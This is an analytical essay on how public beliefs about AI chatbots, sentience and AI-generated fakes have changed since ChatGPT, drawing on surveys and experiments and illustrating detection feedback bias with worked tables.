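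In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, 13% of adults had still heard nothing about chatbots. The figure was 30% among people aged 65 and older, many of whom could be targets for phone scammers who pretend to be a grandson.

Gottfried and colleagues also report that 20% of chatbot users said they ever turned to one for emotional support or advice, and 8% for companionship (10% and 4% of all adults). Without earlier figures, we can't tell whether AI companionship is becoming more common. Guskin and Schreier report a poll by the health research organization KFF in which 29% of Americans said they used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true health information from false, but the poll did not test whether they could.

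Surveys that repeat questions about belief are rarer. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, has run one since 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that in late 2024, 17% of the survey's nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, and 38% were not sure. When they put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, only 11% believed it.

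The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, although Prolific had matched its participants to the population by age and sex. The Prolific group had more experience with AI, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Adjusting for differences like these did not reliably close the gap. If a researcher had used Prolific one year and the representative panel the next, belief in sentient AI would have seemed to rise by six points, even if nobody had changed their mind.

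Surveys of whether people know how chatbots work are also hard to compare over time. In Pew's 2023 quiz, 32% of adults knew how large language models produce answers, according to IT-Online. The figure was 49% among college graduates and 17% among people with no education beyond high school, the Pew Research Center reported. In the Searchlight survey of August 2025, 28% correctly chose next-word guessing. These results don't show whether public knowledge changed, because the two surveys offered different wrong answers, and Pew's quiz let people say they were not sure, while the Searchlight results leave no room for that answer. Knowledge could have fallen, since some people who would have told Pew they were not sure may have guessed correctly in 2025. It could also have risen, if the wrong answers in 2025 were more tempting.

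### Before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release is the best opportunity so far to see how a new capability changes public opinion, because several researchers happened to have data from before it.

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues asked 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023 the same questions about seven situations in which AI might make or assist a decision. Between the two surveys, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations.

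Participants first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. They were not rating chatbots, so if ChatGPT caused the change, it made people warier of quite different systems. The study can't show that ChatGPT was the cause, because there was no similar country without ChatGPT to compare with Switzerland. It also measured what people would accept, which can change even if their understanding doesn't.

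The American evidence shows less change. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared answers from 2021 with those from April and May 2023 and found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. People felt more threatened by AI, gave existing systems more credit for analytical thinking, and thought it more likely that AI would become sentient within 100 years. The researchers corrected for chance findings, since about five of the 93 comparisons would have looked significant at the usual threshold even if nothing had changed. With about 1,200 people in each survey, they could have missed small changes in the other 84.

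*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that attention to AI jumped after ChatGPT's release, while overall sentiment did not shift significantly. People who post about AI are not typical of the public, but the result matches the surveys, in which awareness of AI rose within months and most attitudes changed little. None of these studies measured beliefs about whether a machine could pass as human or talk someone out of an opinion, so they can't be used to estimate how long beliefs about machine deception lag behind capabilities.

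There is even less evidence about the realistic video generators of 2025, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. It seems no one has published survey results for the same question about fake video from before and after these generators appeared. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,500 adults in five countries by Malwarebytes, which sells security software. The share who said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated content*, whose headline rounds the figure up.

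A 19-point rise is too large to be chance if the two samples were comparable, but nothing in the article shows that they were. The company also benefits when people feel defenseless. The survey recorded what people said about their ability but didn't test it. Adults in one experiment correctly judged about 85% of AI-generated and real portraits, so some people who say they can't tell may do better than they think, at least with clean pictures of faces.

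### A year of metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like ___". The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, with four months missing. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790. Software grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged these groups into 20. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%).

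They then scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counted as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they used software to measure how close the metaphor was in meaning to lists of words, such as those for friendly or capable people, and to lists of their opposites.

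Over the period, participants' perceptions of AI's human-likeness rose by 34% and of its warmth by 41%, while perceptions of its competence fell by 8%. Participants increasingly compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The percentages are relative, so a rise from 30 to 40 human-like metaphors in every 100 would be an increase of about 33%.

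The average competence score fell while the models were improving, but this does not necessarily mean people thought AI was getting worse. "Search engine" scores higher on competence than "friend", so the average falls when people switch from the first description to the second, even if their opinion of AI's abilities stays the same.

The decline of the search engine metaphor could be a sign of progress, since a model composes its answers instead of finding them. But 45% of Americans still chose the database in the Searchlight survey a year after Cheng and colleagues finished collecting metaphors. People who come to see AI as a friend instead of a search engine may also become less guarded, because they expect a friend to be on their side. None of the 20 groups of metaphors described AI as a liar, a salesman or a con artist. The closest was the thief, at 0.5%, and those answers were mostly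 about AI taking people's work and jobs. However, people were asked how AI works, so they had little reason to mention its motives.

Different people answered each month, so the study can show change in the group but not in any individual. Cheng and colleagues' sample closely matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but in Pauketat and colleagues' comparison, people on Prolific had much more experience with AI. The move from computer to friend may have happened first among keen users, and it is unclear how far it has spread.

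### Why beliefs change slowly

People who stay away from chatbots will not find out how they have changed. Someone who tried one in early 2023, caught it inventing a book and gave up may accurately remember a model that has since been replaced. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, and 40% said they were not at all likely to use one in the next year. The researchers did not ask when these people had last tried a chatbot. Some may never have tried one, and others may have good reason for distrust, since current chatbots still make things up.

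*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) shows that a bad impression can keep people from using a chatbot that answers most questions well. In the study, 905 current or expecting parents read real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

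These parents were judging the chatbot as they would a person. A person who misunderstands a simple question will probably struggle with a hard one, but AI does not follow this pattern reliably. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 school math problems. It got 82% right, and people got 67%. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to how well ChatGPT did on it, but participants predicted that it would do worse on the problems people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

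In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had solved the problem. The AI solved 66% of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants whose AI had a name and a human manner wanted to use it for everything, compared with 15% of those whose AI was a plain "black box". In the researchers' theoretical model, people who judge AI this way are slow to adopt it and then use it too much. Beliefs about deception might follow the same course. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may doubt that it could out-argue a champion debater, and may believe it can do anything after seeing it do so.

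*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from a model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left their estimate unchanged.

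This looks like the opposite of what Dreyfuss and Raux found, but their participants generalized from one math problem to another, while Vafa and colleagues drew questions from 79 tasks. People seem to generalize much more within a subject than between subjects. If the same is true of deception, someone who learns that AI can write convincing emails may not change their mind about how well it can imitate a voice. Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, people become overconfident in the largest models after seeing only a few answers.

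Lack of first-hand experience is another obstacle. Half of American adults never use chatbots, and only 23% of those 65 and older do. But regular users in the Searchlight survey knew no more than others about how chatbots work, and frequent use helped people detect AI writing mainly when they worked closely with such text. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes sees that it is helpful but doesn't learn what a stranger could do with the same model.

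### Fakes that nobody notices

People also get very little feedback on their mistakes. Suppose a woman sees 100 fake pictures, messages and profiles in a year. She catches 30 and takes the other 70 for real, and nobody corrects her. As far as she knows, she has met 30 fakes and caught every one.

The next year the fakes are better, and she catches only 10 out of 100, but her record still looks perfect. She might notice only that she finds fewer fakes than before, and she could easily conclude that they are becoming rarer.

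Now suppose that one missed fake in ten later comes to light, perhaps because a friend points it out.

| | Caught | Missed | Misses she learns about | Success rate she sees | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 70 | 7 | 30 of 37, or 81% | 30% |
| Second year | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10 of 19, or 53% | 10% |

If she catches a share *h* of the fakes and learns about a share *r* of her misses, the success rate she sees is

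*h* / (*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))

This equals her real success rate only if she learns about every miss. With *r* at 10%, she still greatly overestimates her success rate, but she can see that it is falling, which should make her suspect that the fakes have improved.

She may also call 20 genuine items fake in the first year and never find out. She would then remember catching 50 fakes, although 20 of them were genuine.

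Public beliefs about voice scams may catch up sooner than beliefs about covert persuasion, though nobody has tested this. Fraud victims often discover the deception when their money is gone, whereas someone who believed a fake review or a chatbot's one-sided argument may never find out. Feedback improved people's judgment in the Czech experiment on AI-written text, but many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still chose badly despite 60 rounds of it. They learned only whether their own choice had succeeded, so someone who always picked the AI never saw how the human would have done.

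### When the public is ahead of the evidence

Public beliefs can run ahead of technology as well as lag behind it. In 2024, 17% of Americans in Pauketat and colleagues' representative sample believed that sentient AI existed, although there is no accepted evidence that any AI is sentient. Only 4% of American adults say they use chatbots for companionship, and parents overestimate how many young people do. Half of the respondents to the Malwarebytes survey said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year, though many could only have guessed that AI was involved.

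People who believe in a capability before it exists also make lags harder to measure. Someone who was sure in 2015 that phone scammers could copy any voice from a few seconds of audio was wrong then and is roughly right now, without having learned anything. Researchers who began surveying in 2023 would count this person as well informed.

The same question arises about the growing number of people who say they can't tell what is real. Some may accurately understand their own limits, while others may have started to doubt everything, including true content.

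People who become more suspicious of all videos can catch more fakes without getting better at telling them from genuine ones. Suppose a man watches 1,000 videos a year, of which 50 are fake. At first he doubts 30% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine videos. After a year of alarming news, he doubts 60% of the fakes and 31% of the genuine ones.

| | Fakes he doubts, out of 50 | Genuine videos he doubts, out of 950 |
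|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 | 95 |
| After | 30 | about 295 |

His d′ is about 0.75 in both years, so he is no better at telling real videos from fakes. He caught 15 more fakes in the second year but also rejected about 200 more real videos.

This may be acceptable if he checks what he doubts, for example by looking for the same event in another source. But relatively few people in the Malwarebytes survey had taken specific steps to protect themselves, such as agreeing on a family code word. Widespread doubt also helps people who have something to hide, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it fake.

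Someone who understands fakes should adjust their trust to the situation, for example by trusting a call-back more than a familiar voice. A tracking survey could test for this understanding by including genuine recordings among the fakes and asking which checks people would rely on. It could also ask whether AI can do something it cannot yet do. If belief in that ability rose as fast as belief in AI's real abilities, people would have become more suspicious without learning much about AI.
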